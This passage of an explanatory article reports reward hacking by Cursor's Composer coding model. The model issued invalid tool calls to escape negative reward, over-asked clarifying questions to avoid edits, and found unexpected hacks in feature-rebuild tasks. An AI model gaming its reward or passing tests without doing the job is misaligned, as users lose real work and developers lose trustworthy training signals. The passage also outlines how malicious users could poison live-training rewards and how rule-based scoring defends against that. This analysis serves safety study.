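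Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The model reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid tool calls as failures.

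Another mistake in the reward was harder to fix with a simple rule. Cursor based part of the reward on the model's edits, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and corrected it.

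Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploitation more likely, but also easier to discover because real users complain when the model stops being useful. Users will complain about the annoying clarifying questions, but they are less likely to complain about flaws they can't see, such as insecure code, or flaws they like, such as the flattery in GPT-4o.

The post does not discuss malicious users. An attacker could accept Composer's insecure edits and undo its secure ones, and if the reward reflected those choices, Composer would receive configuration-dependent feedback without anyone pressing a rating button. The volume of honest use should dilute such an attack on common tasks, but would offer less protection for a rarely used library or website. Frequent updates would let an attacker see quickly whether the attack was working. They could also help the model recover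 sooner after the attacker left, provided enough honest users worked on the same kind of task.

Developers can avoid malicious ratings by replacing user ratings with automatic checks. Sanderson and colleagues note that the training method GRPO, when used with fixed rules to score responses, has no outside preference labels for an attacker to reverse. For a programming task, a rule might require the code to pass a set of tests.

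Cursor used many tasks of this kind to train Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. For some of them, an AI system removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Cursor reports that creating such tasks on a large scale led to unexpected reward hacking. Users cannot change the result of a fixed test by giving false ratings, but a model can still learn to pass the test without doing the job properly.
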